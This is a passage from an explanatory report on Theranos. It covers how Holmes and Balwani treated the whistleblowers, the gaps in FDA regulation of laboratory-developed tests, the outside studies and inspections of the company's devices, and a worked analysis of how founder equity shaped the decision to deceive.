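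Rosendorff, the laboratory director, warned Holmes at about the same time. In August 2013 he emailed her that the device was not ready and that the laboratory had problems with staffing and training, according to MassDevice. He then went to see her about the accuracy of three tests, choosing her over Balwani because Balwani often dismissed his concerns. Holmes had a countdown to the launch posted on her office window. Rosendorff testified that she was trembling and seemed nervous but not surprised. She offered him conventional machines instead of a delay to the launch.

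After the launch, he was dealing with results that had already gone to patients. The fingerstick bicarbonate test, for example, did badly in validation, and Theranos was voiding its results. According to an internal email that prosecutors showed the jury, Holmes did not want this mentioned, and staff were supposed to tell doctors who asked about a missing result that the test was unavailable for that sample.

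Rosendorff also had to answer doctors who doubted the results they did receive. He testified that he often had to "come up with reasons other than test performance", McGinn reports. Some of the requests for explanations came from Holmes's brother Christian. Rosendorff wrote to him, "My first duty is not to Theranos but to the patient," according to *Was Elizabeth Holmes like Steve Jobs?* (2021), a repost of a news report. Christian forwarded the message to Holmes and Balwani. Rosendorff got his way that time, and the patient had a conventional test on blood from a vein.

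He later asked Theranos to take his name off the laboratory's license, telling Holmes that he felt "pressured to vouch for results" he did not trust. She replied, "How sad and disappointing to see this from you." He resigned in November 2014. NBC Washington reported that he had once thought Theranos could be the next Apple but had come to believe that its executives put money and public image ahead of patients.

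Holmes's lawyers cross-examined Adam Rosendorff, Theranos's former laboratory director, for four days, longer than they questioned any other witness. They portrayed him as an incompetent director who avoided doctors' calls in the fall of 2014 while he looked for another job. He was looking for one, and in January 2015 he started as laboratory director at the genetic-testing company Invitae. But a director who had lost confidence in his laboratory would also look for another job, so the search is weak evidence about whether his complaints were right. His emails are better evidence because he wrote them years before anyone faced charges.

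Rosendorff tried to meet Holmes after her trial, according to Dark Daily. Her lawyers, Cline, Downey and colleagues, cited new evidence in *Ms. Holmes' Motion for a New Trial* (2022). Davila denied that motion and two others.

### Tyler Shultz

Shultz first told Holmes in person that he doubted the validation reports. She sent him to Daniel Young, the vice president, who eventually conceded that "sometimes Elizabeth exaggerates in an interview setting", according to McGinn. Young's concession did not explain why figures in the reports differed from the laboratory's data.

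*The Theranos Whistleblower* (Skeet, Lee and Cabral) reports that when Shultz asked for a second meeting, Holmes said she was too busy and told him to write to her. In early 2014 he emailed her about quality control and the company's use of other machines for proficiency testing. He wrote that he felt "a responsibility to tell you what I see so we can work toward solutions."

*Ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes says 'I don't know' 600-plus times* (Dunn, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) quoted the replies to Shultz. Holmes answered that evening, calling his comments "very, very serious" and saying her teams would need time to go through them "line by line". Balwani replied next. He called one of Shultz's remarks "reckless" and "based on absolute ignorance", and wrote that he would have held anyone else accountable "in the strongest way". He said he had taken the time to respond only because Shultz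 was a director's grandson, and that the only further email he wanted on the subject was an apology.

Shultz gave two weeks' notice. His parents had urged him to avoid conflict by saying he was leaving to get a PhD.

Tyler told his grandfather, George Shultz, the same day. George said the company was trying to convince him that Tyler was stupid. He said he didn't believe that, but he did think Tyler was wrong. He also said Theranos devices were in use on medevac helicopters and in operating rooms. Tyler replied that this could not be true because the devices barely worked inside Theranos.

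### Erika Cheung

Cheung started in research, testing assays on the Edison. Each time she ran a vitamin D test on her own blood, the Edison showed a deficiency that conventional machines did not. In November 2013, a month after joining, she tried to alert colleagues to vitamin D quality-control failures, according to Fox Business's *Elizabeth Holmes trial*.

In December, Theranos moved Cheung and three colleagues to the patient laboratory, which was short of staff. The four wrote that they were "deeply upset" and wanted to stay in research. Their manager passed on Balwani's reply that the laboratory needed them for one or two months. In *Reassignment to CLIA*, Cheung (2013) thanked the manager and said she had no problem helping. The U.S. Attorney's Office said she began working on patients' samples in October, so either she was helping the laboratory before the formal move or that date is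 too early.

A supervisor told her not to speak up about the failures, according to Dunn and colleagues. She later refused to run a patient's hepatitis C sample on the Edison and, after talking to a laboratory director, used a commercial kit. Balwani was angry when he found out. MassDevice reported that when she took the quality-control failures to him, he asked what made her think she was "qualified to make these calls" and told her she had to process patients' samples "without question" if she wanted to stay. She resigned in April 2014.

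Cheung and Tyler Shultz also bypassed Holmes and Balwani by discussing the laboratory over dinner with George Shultz, a director who had already decided to trust Holmes. George Shultz later testified that he had nothing to look into because he did not know of a problem, although the two employees, who both worked with the Edison, had told him of one.

Cheung emailed government regulators at CMS a detailed complaint about the laboratory in September 2015, more than a year after she left Theranos. CMS inspectors arrived later that month.

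### The directors who came after Rosendorff

Mark Pandori, who directed the laboratory jointly with Rosendorff, had already left. He had asked that Holmes check her claims about the tests with the laboratory directors before she made them to the press. Balwani refused, and Pandori resigned that day, after five months in the job.

Theranos then had two openings for people who would vouch for its results. It gave one to Sunil Dhawan, Balwani's dermatologist, who worked a total of ten hours. Lynette Sawyer, who served as co-director, never entered the laboratory.

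Federal rules require a director's signature to show that a qualified person has examined a test and would have refused to approve a bad one. A director who signs without looking approves good and bad tests alike, so the signature doesn't show whether a test is good. It still satisfies the rule on paper and gives regulators someone to hold responsible.

Rosendorff's signatures are harder to judge. He was qualified and had access to the validation reports, but Kingshuk Das, a later director, testified that he himself would never have signed them. Holmes's lawyers stressed this disagreement in their closing argument because it suggested that she could reasonably have trusted Rosendorff's approval. It also shows how much approval depended on who was director. The directors who objected left, and for a crucial year the company replaced them with people who were rarely present.

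### Deadlines and separate teams

Holmes decided when validation would happen. On a Saturday in July 2013, she instructed Gangakhedkar to validate the Edison in parallel with other tests on which work was to begin that Monday. She had also promised Walgreens a September launch, so any scientist who reported a problem was in effect asking her to break that promise and delay a payment the company needed. Gangakhedkar and Rosendorff both asked for more time, but neither had the authority to grant it.

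Employees also had trouble seeing the whole problem. In 2012 Holmes ordered extra confidentiality around certain methods "even inside a given team". Years earlier, according to McGinn, the engineer Aaron Moore had worried that the engineering and chemistry groups each tested their own parts of the device and that nobody tested the complete system. If an employee who knew only one part reported that it had failed, a manager could always say the fault lay elsewhere.

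On a Friday in May 2014, Young told Holmes that a new way of running electrolyte tests, such as those for sodium and potassium, would be ready for patients' samples on Tuesday. He also wrote that fingerstick samples gave much less precise results than diluted blood from a vein. He had two possible explanations and planned to test them the following week, at about the time the method went into use. Balwani praised the work and, as the earlier Theranos email showed, wanted to keep the calibration method from almost everyone in the patient laboratory. Because of the deadline and the secrecy, technicians would have run the tests without knowing that Young had not yet found the cause of the imprecision.

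Rosendorff was the exception, and he did not object. "Congratulations on cracking this," he wrote to Young the next day. Although he gave warnings at other times, this reply shows that he did not oppose every hurried change. A few months later, he asked to be removed from the lab's license.

### Blaming the laboratory

Holmes and Balwani often blamed bad results on the people who produced them. Balwani questioned Cheung's qualifications and called Shultz ignorant. He had some reason to ask how much they knew, since both were recent graduates, but anyone could check the numbers they complained about, and the experienced directors had similar complaints.

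Texts between Holmes and Balwani described the laboratory as a "disaster zone". They may have sincerely believed that careless staff were the main problem. But a wrong result was just as bad for a patient if a technician had caused it, and Holmes and Balwani kept the service open.

Theranos used the same explanation in public after the CMS inspection. In March 2016 Balwani circulated a statement for the Wall Street Journal saying that the agency's findings concerned how the laboratory had used certain technologies, not their "fundamental integrity". Das (2016), in *statement*, replied that he thought it was accurate. This is hard to reconcile with his testimony that he found the Edison unsuitable for patients. He may have meant only that the statement correctly described what CMS had inspected. Holmes was also his boss, and she received the reply.

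At trial, Holmes's lawyers argued that federal rules made Rosendorff responsible for the results. He was legally responsible, but he lacked the authority that should have come with that responsibility. Theranos had withheld quality-control data from him, and staff had sometimes ignored his instructions.

### Confidentiality agreements and lawyers

In spring 2015 Holmes and Balwani learned that John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal was investigating Theranos, and they tried to work out who was talking to him. By May Balwani had named Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff in a text to Holmes, who answered, "I know." According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, she then tried to silence all three with threats of lawsuits.

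Cheung had signed a nondisclosure agreement when she resigned. In June 2015 Theranos threatened to sue her for breaking it by speaking to Carreyrou. She still wrote to CMS about three months later.

Theranos approached Tyler Shultz through his family. He went to the house of his grandfather, George Shultz, expecting a private conversation, and George asked him to sign a one-page document to make the matter go away. When Tyler agreed, his grandfather said that two Theranos lawyers were in the house and went to get them. Carreyrou told ABC that the lawyers were "extremely aggressive" and wanted Tyler to sign a document naming the Journal's other sources. George warned that the article would ruin Tyler's career. Tyler never signed. Private investigators also followed him, according to Skeet and colleagues.

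A company can reasonably protect its trade secrets, and a former employee who gives a reporter internal documents may well break an agreement. But knowing that the machine kept failing its quality checks would have helped patients and their doctors, who had no other way to find out, without helping a competitor build one. The threats could work even if Theranos had no chance of winning in court, because Shultz's family had to pay for lawyers long before a judge could rule.

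### Evidence in Holmes's favor

Rosendorff agreed that Holmes had never told him to report a result he knew was inaccurate. The emails are consistent with this. In them, Holmes and her brother pressed him to reassure doctors and stay on schedule, but did not order him to falsify a result. Objections sometimes helped individual patients, as when Rosendorff arranged the conventional test.

Das said that Holmes encouraged him in 2016 to look for problems. Her lawyers told the jury that he sounded like a defense witness and had been "part of a reform effort" with her support. This is evidence that she could accept bad news. But by then CMS had found deficiencies that put patients in immediate jeopardy, and federal rules required the company to respond. She also resisted Das's conclusion that the device was at fault. In 2013 and 2014, when no regulator was forcing the company to act, employees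 with similar complaints got much less support from her.

Holmes admitted at trial that the company had been "aggressive" toward its former employees in 2015 and said she regretted it. She also conceded that the CMS report vindicated the quality-control concerns Cheung and Shultz had raised in early 2014.

The four cases may not be typical. McGinn describes ten Theranos scientists and engineers, including these four and Pandori. Eight of the ten resigned, and Balwani fired a ninth, Diana Dupuy, who had reported sloppy laboratory work. But McGinn chose people who had acted responsibly in difficult situations and drew largely on Carreyrou's book. An employee who reported a fault and saw managers fix it would have been much less likely to be among the ten, so these cases cannot show how often Theranos ignored complaints.

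### What the four gave up

It is unclear whether any of the four held Theranos stock or options. Startup employees commonly earn their options over four years and get none if they leave within the first year. On those terms, Cheung, who stayed about seven months, and Shultz, who stayed about eight, would have left with none. Rosendorff would have earned part of a grant in his 19 months, and Gangakhedkar could have earned all of a grant made when she joined in 2009. Both would still have had to pay for the shares, and might not have wanted to invest in a company whose product they distrusted.

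Rosendorff gave up a $240,000 salary but was working again within about two months. Shultz went to a research center at Stanford and later started a diagnostics company.

Shultz's legal costs were much larger than any pay he lost. His family spent $400,000 on lawyers according to Skeet and colleagues, or $500,000 according to Kawasaki's *Tyler Shultz*. He was 22 when he reported Theranos and 31 when the jury convicted Holmes (NPR, 2022). During the dispute, his grandfather tried to arrange a deal between him and the company, and Holmes kept coming to Shultz family gatherings.

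## Outside tests of the technology

No outsider had to test the Edison before Theranos used it on patients. Regulators and university researchers examined the company in 2015 and 2016, but by then Theranos had stopped or nearly stopped using the Edison, and some of them tested other machines.

### How the Edison avoided FDA review

A manufacturer that wants to sell a blood test to laboratories normally needs the FDA's permission. The agency has long made an exception for laboratory-developed tests. *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests*, a briefing by the law firm Haynes Boone, defines these as tests for clinical use that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The FDA held that it had the power to regulate them as medical devices but mostly chose not to, a policy known as enforcement discretion.

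The policy makes sense for a hospital laboratory that develops a test for a rare disease, because a manufacturer might never sell one. Theranos had much larger plans. Its 2010 partnership with Walgreens was meant to put its devices in stores, outside the laboratory that had developed the tests. In 2012 the two companies split the plan into two phases because of regulatory requirements, according to Cline and colleagues. Theranos would first test blood in central laboratories, and place devices in stores only after regulators approved them. It never reached the second phase.

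The Edison therefore stayed in Theranos's own laboratory, where the company could treat its tests as laboratory-developed.

### The 2024 rule and the 2025 ruling

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have ended the exception in stages over four years, as Gonzalez (2025) explained in *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*. Gonzalez's law firm represented two of the plaintiffs who sued to stop the rule, a professional association and a physician.

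Judge Sean Jordan, of a federal district court in Texas, struck down the whole rule on March 31, 2025. He held that Congress had created a separate system for laboratory testing in 1988 and put CMS in charge of it, according to Venable's *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s LDT Final Rule* (2025). The FDA did not appeal. On September 19, 2025, it restored the earlier wording of its regulation, according to its page *Laboratory Developed Tests*. AABB, an association for blood banking and transfusion medicine, had opposed the rule, arguing that it could burden laboratories, hold back innovation and harm patient care (AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025)).

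An American laboratory can therefore still develop a test, validate it and use it on patients without FDA clearance. The FDA is arguably in a weaker position than in 2013, when it could at least claim that it was choosing not to regulate these tests. A court has since held that it has no authority to regulate them as devices.

Tyler Shultz doubted that a mandatory FDA review would have stopped Theranos. But a review before the launch would at least have delayed it, because in September 2013 the company had no finished validation of the Edison to submit.

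### "Stealth research"

Theranos did not have to publish its data in a scientific journal either. In February 2015, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable medical research, criticized the company's "stealth research" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Newspapers and business magazines had covered the technology at length, but Theranos had not published its evidence in the peer-reviewed literature, where other scientists could examine it.

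Theranos answered that FDA review was a better check than publication. This was partly right, because a journal's reviewers usually see only what authors send them, while the FDA can demand more data and inspect the company. But FDA review is evidence only about the tests the agency has reviewed. When Ioannidis wrote, the FDA had not cleared any of Theranos's tests, and the company was still using the Edison on patients.

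### One cleared test, on another machine

The FDA cleared only one Theranos test, in July 2015. The test detected antibodies to herpes simplex virus type 1, the usual cause of cold sores. Theranos used the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The test also received a waiver that allowed people without laboratory training to run it. Theranos would have needed such a waiver to put devices in stores.

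In Holmes's appeal, Cline and colleagues cited the FDA's decision as evidence that the technology worked. The decision is probably the best outside evidence in her favor, because a regulator had examined the data and accepted them. However, the test ran on the 4-series, which Theranos never used on patients.

A herpes antibody test is also easier to get right than most Edison tests, because it only has to put a sample on the right side of a cutoff. If the cutoff is 1.0 and an infected person's true value is 3.0, a test that reads 20% low gives 2.4, which is still correctly positive. A vitamin D or thyroid test has to report the amount itself, and a 20% error could change a doctor's decision. Good performance on the herpes test was therefore weak evidence that the same device could measure hormones or vitamins.

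### The FDA inspection

FDA investigators arrived unannounced in August 2015, the month after the clearance, to inspect Theranos as a medical device manufacturer. Besides the missing design validation, they objected to the nanotainer, the small tube for fingerstick blood. They considered it an uncleared medical device that Theranos was shipping between states. Staff filled the tubes in stores and sent them to the laboratory, so this part of the system was never confined to one building.

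According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Holmes and Balwani had boasted in private messages that they could "run circles around others and fda". During the inspections they conceded that things were "[g]oing bad so far" and told each other to pray.

The investigators checked how Theranos designed and controlled its products. They could find that a study was missing, but they did not run blood samples to see whether Theranos's results were right.

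### The Mount Sinai comparison

Anyone near a Theranos center could buy a test and compare the result with another laboratory's. But one customer's result is weak evidence, and the company could try to influence it. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Holmes and Balwani tried in spring 2015 to make sure the reporter John Carreyrou got a fingerstick rather than a vein draw.

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, organized a much larger comparison of Theranos with Quest and LabCorp, the two largest testing companies in the United States. Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues published the study, *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*, in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* on March 28, 2016.

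The team recruited 60 healthy adults in the Phoenix area and collected their blood between July 27 and July 31, 2015. Each person fasted and gave blood four times within six and a half hours. The first and last samples came from a vein at a clinic, and the researchers divided them between Quest and LabCorp. In between, each person had a finger prick at each of two Theranos centers. All three companies reported the same 22 measures, which included blood cell counts, cholesterol and a marker of inflammation.

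| | Theranos | LabCorp | Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per person | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Measurements missing | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Results outside the company's normal range | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

Healthy people should mostly have normal results, so the extra abnormal results from Theranos suggested false alarms. Such false alarms could lead to repeat tests and unnecessary visits to a doctor. But each company set its own normal ranges, so some of the difference could have come from the ranges rather than the measurements.

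Cholesterol was more worrying because Theranos's numbers themselves were low. At a total cholesterol of 200 milligrams per deciliter, Theranos's results were 9.3% lower than those of the other laboratories, which agreed with each other to within 1.9%. The federal limit for total error was 10%, so the bias alone nearly reached it. If repeated Theranos results also varied by 2%, just over a third of them would have exceeded the limit.

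Theranos's results were also about 7% low for LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, and about 13% low for HDL, the "good" kind. Doctors use these figures to decide who should take statins, so a low LDL result could leave a patient without a drug that would help.

Other results were better for Theranos. Its triglyceride results and red blood cell counts agreed with those of the other laboratories, and its counts of the different types of white blood cell were more precise. Kidd and colleagues found significant differences between the services on 15 of the 22 measures, but on some of these Quest and LabCorp also differed from each other.

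Theranos dismissed the study as flawed. The researchers had accounted for the fact that Theranos's samples were taken at different times from the others. Timing mattered because blood changes during the day, and thirteen of the measures differed between the early and late samples. The researchers placed the finger pricks between two vein draws, so a steady change over the day would largely cancel out, and they adjusted for time in their analysis.

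The researchers acknowledged more serious limits. They did not send Theranos several tubes from the same finger prick, so they could not measure how much its results varied by chance. They also could not tell whether the errors came from the finger prick, the journey to California, the preparation of the sample or the machine.

The study is evidence that Theranos's service had problems even without the Edison, but it cannot show how accurate the Edison was. Theranos had stopped using the device by the time the volunteers gave blood, and none of the 22 measures was among the twelve tests the Edison had ever run on patients. Theranos never used the miniLab on patients, so the cholesterol results must have come from other companies' machines.

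### The CMS inspection

CMS inspectors arrived at the laboratory without notice in September 2015, soon after Erika Cheung's complaint, and finished their work in November.

CMS sent Theranos its findings on January 25, 2016, in a 121-page report with a four-page cover letter. CMS concluded that the laboratory's deficiencies put patients in "immediate jeopardy", which under federal rules means that a laboratory's violations have caused, are causing or are likely to cause serious injury, harm or death. The inspectors did not have to identify an injured patient to reach this conclusion.

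Federal inspectors found quality-control failures on the Edison and on modified commercial machines, and that Theranos had kept reporting patients' results after failed checks. Their finding of immediate jeopardy covered the laboratory's practices and procedures as a whole, not just the Edison.

Holmes's lawyers, Cline and colleagues, argued that CMS had assessed only whether Theranos documented that it was following the rules and its own policies, not whether its test results were accurate. They were right that the inspectors did not retest patients' blood. But the documents included quality-control records, and a failed quality-control check is also evidence about how well the machine worked.

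Judge Davila admitted excerpts from the report only as evidence of what Holmes knew and intended, so the jury could not treat them as proof that the findings were true. Holmes received the report after the investors had paid, but Nguyen accepted that it could still be relevant, because what Holmes knew about the laboratory in late 2015 made it more likely that she had known it earlier.

Theranos sent CMS a plan to correct the problems, and the agency rejected parts of it. In July 2016 CMS fined the company and moved to revoke the California laboratory's certificate and to bar Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. Theranos closed its clinical laboratory late that year and, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, agreed in 2017 not to reopen it for at least two years.

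### Das's review of the Edison

Kingshuk Das held a post equivalent to laboratory director at the University of California, Los Angeles, before Holmes hired him to deal with the inspection. He was an employee, but his review belongs with the outside checks because Theranos did it in response to CMS and sent the agency the results.

The review, called a patient impact assessment, examined whether faulty tests could have harmed patients. Das used validation reports, quality-control results and the distribution of patients' results. The distribution can reveal errors without retesting patients on a second machine. For example, Das told Holmes that the Edison's prostate test was giving women results that should have been possible only in men.

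CMS's inspectors had looked at only some of the records, and Das told Holmes that the failures they cited were a "representative sample" of a larger number. He found problems with every Edison test and in several periods, which made it unlikely that one bad batch or one careless employee was to blame.

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Holmes still blamed laboratory practice rather than the device, and she pressed for that explanation in the assessment before Theranos submitted it. The explanation did not account for why the Edison had also done badly in the company's own validation studies. Das was not satisfied with it and never put the device back into use.

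Holmes approved the final document, which concluded that every reported Edison test might have affected patients. Some of the results may have been correct, but Theranos could not tell which patients had received wrong results or how large the errors were.

### The voided results

In March 2016 Theranos voided all its Edison results from 2014 and 2015, between 50,000 and 60,000 in total. It told CMS that it was acting "out of an extreme abundance of caution" and because it was dissatisfied with its earlier quality oversight. Theranos, much like Holmes in her own explanation, was blaming supervision rather than the machine.

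Das later testified that federal rules required Theranos to act, because a laboratory must correct results it finds to be wrong. Cline and colleagues replied that no rule required the company to void every Edison test. The difference mattered in court because prosecutors generally cannot use a voluntary safety measure as proof of guilt. Nguyen wrote that the evidence could support either view and upheld Judge Davila's decision to let the jury hear about the voided tests.

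Both positions have some support. The rule on corrections covers erroneous results, and Das had not shown that all of these results were erroneous. But Theranos had no reliable way to tell which ones were, so it could not have corrected only those.

A patient tested in January 2014 waited more than two years for the correction, and even the last Edison patients waited at least eight months. By then, their doctors might already have changed a prescription or ruled out a disease because of a result that Theranos later withdrew.

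Holmes continued to reassure investors after Theranos voided the results. The next month, in April 2016, she met representatives of RDV, the DeVos family's investment firm, and played down the press coverage and CMS's concerns.

### The 2018 miniLab paper

Theranos eventually published data on its technology. Two narrow papers that shared authors with the miniLab project appeared in 2017. One described how to make a viral protein for a herpes test, and the other how to detect damaged red cells in a sample. The main paper, *Engineering of a miniaturized, robotic clinical laboratory*, by Nourse, Engel and colleagues, came out on January 19, 2018, less than eight months before the company closed. It described the miniLab and reported tests of it on four kinds of measurement.

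| Assay or panel | What the team tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zika virus | Blood with known amounts of virus added | Detected 55 copies of the virus's genetic material per milliliter in all 26 repeats |
| Herpes simplex type 2 antibodies | 202 samples, compared with an established test | Found 71 of 75 positives (94.7%) and all 127 negatives (100%) |
| Cholesterol and triglycerides | 100 to 103 samples, compared with a Siemens machine | Total cholesterol 1.9% high, triglycerides 4.3% high, HDL 6.2% high, LDL 8.9% low |
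| Lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell) | 95 to 123 samples, compared with an FDA-cleared method | Typical cell counts within 4% |

The herpes results were good, but with only 75 positive samples, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate was wide, from 87% to 98%. The team took the stricter approach of counting unclear results as misses, and these made up two of the four misses.

The miniLab's HDL and LDL cholesterol results differed from the Siemens results by more than recommended limits allow. At an HDL of 40, a level that doctors use to judge the risk of heart disease, the miniLab read 9.3% high, or about 44. Nourse and colleagues attributed the gaps to known differences between methods of measuring cholesterol. That is plausible, but a comparison with one other machine cannot show which of the two was wrong.

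The miniLab's results were also consistent. When the team ran the same samples on three devices over five days, total cholesterol readings varied by 2% or less. The team removed some outliers, following a published guideline that allowed at most one removal per device for each measure and sample. It posted its data and analysis scripts online so outsiders could check the calculations.

All 45 authors, including Holmes and Daniel Young, were current or former Theranos employees. In their conflict-of-interest statement, they disclosed that each of them might have received equity in the company or might receive it later. Fourteen were also inventors on related Theranos patents or patent applications. The data could still be right, but nobody outside the company had repeated the measurements.

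The paper also did not show how the miniLab performed on fingerstick blood, which was central to Theranos's promise. The team took blood from its volunteers' veins and bought the remaining samples from commercial suppliers. No single machine ran all four kinds of test. The case had room for either the microscope or the part that heats and cools genetic material, so the team used separate versions.

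At best, the paper shows that Theranos's engineers had built a small machine that could do several difficult measurements fairly well on blood from a vein. It does not cover the Edison, and it cannot support Holmes's claims in 2013 and 2014 that Theranos was already testing patients on a device that could run more than 1,000 tests.

### What each check could detect

The table counts the months from September 9, 2013, when Theranos announced the Walgreens service.

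| Check | Date | Months after launch | What it examined | Could it show that the Edison was inaccurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | July 2015 | 22 | One herpes test on the 4-series | No |
| FDA inspection | August–September 2015 | 23–24 | Design records and the nanotainer | Only indirectly |
| CMS inspection | Report in January 2016 | 28 | Laboratory records, including Edison quality control | Partly |
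| Das's review for CMS | March 2016 | 30 | Edison validation, quality control and patients' results | Yes |
| Mount Sinai study | Published March 2016 | 30 | 22 measures on other companies' machines | No |
| miniLab paper | January 2018 | 52 | Four assays or panels on the miniLab | No |

The Mount Sinai researchers compared results from real blood samples, but the samples were not run on the Edison, so the study could not show how well that device worked. CMS and Das examined the Edison, but they relied on records that Theranos had made and kept. If the laboratory had deleted more failed readings or recorded fewer checks, CMS and Das would have had less to find.

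An outside laboratory could have avoided both problems by testing the same patients' blood on an Edison and on a standard machine, but Theranos had never delivered a device even to the Johns Hopkins researchers.

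## How much the founders' equity explains

Owning half of a company valued at $9 billion gave Holmes a strong reason to hide the Edison's failures. But much of the same behavior could have come from her control of the company, which made it harder for anyone to stop her, from her apparent belief in its future, or from its shortage of cash when the service opened. The evidence best fits a founder who expected the technology to work eventually and lied about what it could do in the meantime.

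### Four explanations

If money drove Holmes, she would have hidden whatever threatened the share price, and employees with little or no stock would have been more willing to speak up. At sentencing, prosecutors wrote that Holmes had put "the prospect of billions of dollars" ahead of patients' safety and honesty toward investors, Law & Crime reported.

Holmes's control of Theranos made her hard to overrule, though it gave her no reason to mislead anyone. If control was the main cause of the deception, similar deception should be rarer, or end sooner, at companies where the board can remove the founder.

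A sincere believer would have kept her shares, spent money on improving the device and invited experts to examine it. She would have had much less reason to hide which machines she was using, except to protect trade secrets.

Cash pressure would have affected any manager, even one who owned no stock. If it was the main cause of the deception, Theranos should have deceived people most when money was short and less once investors had paid.

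Weak regulation made each of these causes more damaging. Theranos didn't need outside approval to use the Edison on patients, so Holmes could raise money on an unproven device, set aside her scientists' objections and open on the date she had promised Walgreens.

### A worked example

Suppose a company learns that its device has failed the company's own tests. It can launch anyway and keep quiet, or disclose the failure and delay the launch. If it launches, there is a 20% chance that its engineers fix the device before anyone finds out, and the company is then worth $9 billion, Theranos's peak valuation. Otherwise the failure comes out and the company is worth nothing. If it discloses the failure, it is worth $1 billion. All the numbers except the $9 billion are illustrative.

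The founder owns half the shares. A scientist has options to buy 0.01% of the company at a price set when it was worth $1 billion, so the options are worth something only if the company's value rises above that.

| | Founder with half the shares | Scientist with a small option grant |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, device fixed in time (20%) | $4.5 billion | $800,000 |
| Launch, failure exposed (80%) | $0 | $0 |
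| Average from launching | $900 million | $160,000 |
| Disclose | $500 million | $0 |
| Advantage of launching | $400 million | $160,000 |
| Personal loss on exposure that would cancel the advantage | $500 million | $200,000 |

Launching pays better on average for both of them, because their shares and options can't fall below zero and could be worth far more if the device is fixed. Other people bear the rest of the losses. If exposure also costs patients and business partners $1.5 billion, launching is worth an average of $600 million to everyone together (20% × $9 billion − 80% × $1.5 billion), compared with $1 billion from disclosing. The founder still makes an average of $400 million more by launching than by disclosing.

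With these numbers, any shareholder gains from launching if the chance of a fix is above one in nine, whether they own half the company or a single share. A larger stake still matters because it can outweigh more of a person's other concerns. A loss of $200,000, about ten months of Rosendorff's salary, would cancel a scientist's gain from launching if the company were exposed, and a ruined career could easily cost more. It would take a loss of $500 million to cancel the founder's gain. Equity can therefore have a strong effect on a founder and a weak one on the laboratory staff, even if they all own some.

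The other explanations change different parts of the example. If the company would run out of money during a delay, disclosing is worth nothing, and launching looks better whatever the odds of a fix, even to a salaried manager who only wants to keep the job. A founder who sincerely believes a fix has an 80% chance values launching at $3.6 billion. Control determines whether the founder or the board decides, and outside testing makes it more likely that someone finds the failure before the engineers fix it.

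### What the example leaves out

Most people would value their first $500 million far more than the next $4 billion. A founder who mainly wanted to be rich would probably take a guaranteed $500 million over a one-in-five chance of $4.5 billion, so the example overstates the financial incentive.

The equity explanation also leaves out the risk of prison. Holmes was sentenced to more than eleven years, which could outweigh any number of shares, but only if she expected such a sentence when she made her decisions.

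The damage to a founder's reputation also depends on how the company fails. Venture capitalists wrote to Judge Davila on Holmes's behalf, saying that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. He replied at sentencing that none of them had endorsed "failure by fraud", according to a transcript published by GPB, a public broadcaster. If Theranos had failed honestly in 2013, Holmes might have lost her company without ending her career.

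Finally, Holmes made many decisions over several years. Wayne Guay, the Wharton accounting professor, told Knowledge at Wharton that frauds sometimes start with small lies, which then need "bigger and bigger lies" to back them up. By 2014, investors had already bought shares because of false claims, so telling the truth would have had much worse consequences for Holmes than it would have a year earlier. Fear of exposure was by then a reason to continue, whatever had made her start.

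### Why Holmes never sold

Holmes never sold any of her Theranos shares, a point her lawyers stressed at sentencing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elizabeth Holmes gets more than 11 years in prison for Theranos scam* (2022). One of the lawyers, Kevin Downey, told Judge Davila that she had turned down tens of millions of dollars for stock in 2010. He also said she never spent the money on "jets or boats", Courthouse News reported.

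The refusal to sell in 2010 rules out the simplest money explanation, that a founder inflated the price to cash out. But it does little to show whether the motive was belief or a bet on a higher price, since a founder who expected the shares to rise would also have refused. By 2014, the shares had risen in value on paper.

Holmes may also have kept her shares to keep control. She owned just over half the shares in early 2014, so selling a few percent before then could have cost her the majority. The Class B shares removed that risk, and she still did not sell. However, she was asking investors to buy shares for much of that period, and they tend to be frightened when a founder is selling at the same time.

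Balwani's lawyers made a similar argument, writing that he "never sought fame or recognition", according to Fortune's *Elizabeth Holmes ex lover Ramesh Balwani sentenced to nearly 13 years* (2022). He had a large stake without voting control, and his jury convicted him on every count, so a person could take part in the fraud without Holmes's voting power. But he had her backing and was in a relationship with her, so he is a poor test of the effect of equity without control.

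### Belief, concealment and cash

Some of the best evidence that Holmes believed in the technology is that Theranos asked the FDA to examine it. Cline and colleagues wrote that the company gave the agency data on its 4-series device in 2013, with results for each of the four kinds of assay, and sought approval for the whole system in 2014. Someone who thought the device was a sham would have had little reason to do this voluntarily. Prosecutors alleged that the FDA had required Theranos to apply, which weakens the argument, but the agency later cleared one test. Holmes's lawyers also cited nearly 150 American patents, which are weaker evidence because patent examiners do not check how accurate a device is.

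Belief in the 4-series does not explain why Holmes hid the commercial machines. A founder who was merely optimistic could have told investors that the Edison ran twelve tests and that a better device was coming. She could also have let her partners test the Edison. At sentencing, Davila recalled that Walgreens had received Edisons that were secured, perhaps with tape, and that the chain could not test accurately. Theranos had trade secrets to protect, but Walgreens could have checked the machine's results on blood samples of known concentration without opening it.

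Robert Hughes, who teaches business ethics at Wharton, likewise told Knowledge at Wharton that it is a scandal when executives lie about the current state of a startup's technology, but not when the technology later disappoints. Even the prosecutors seemed to accept that Holmes had partly deceived herself, describing her as "blinded by ambition" and living in a "reality distortion field", according to the Portland Press Herald.

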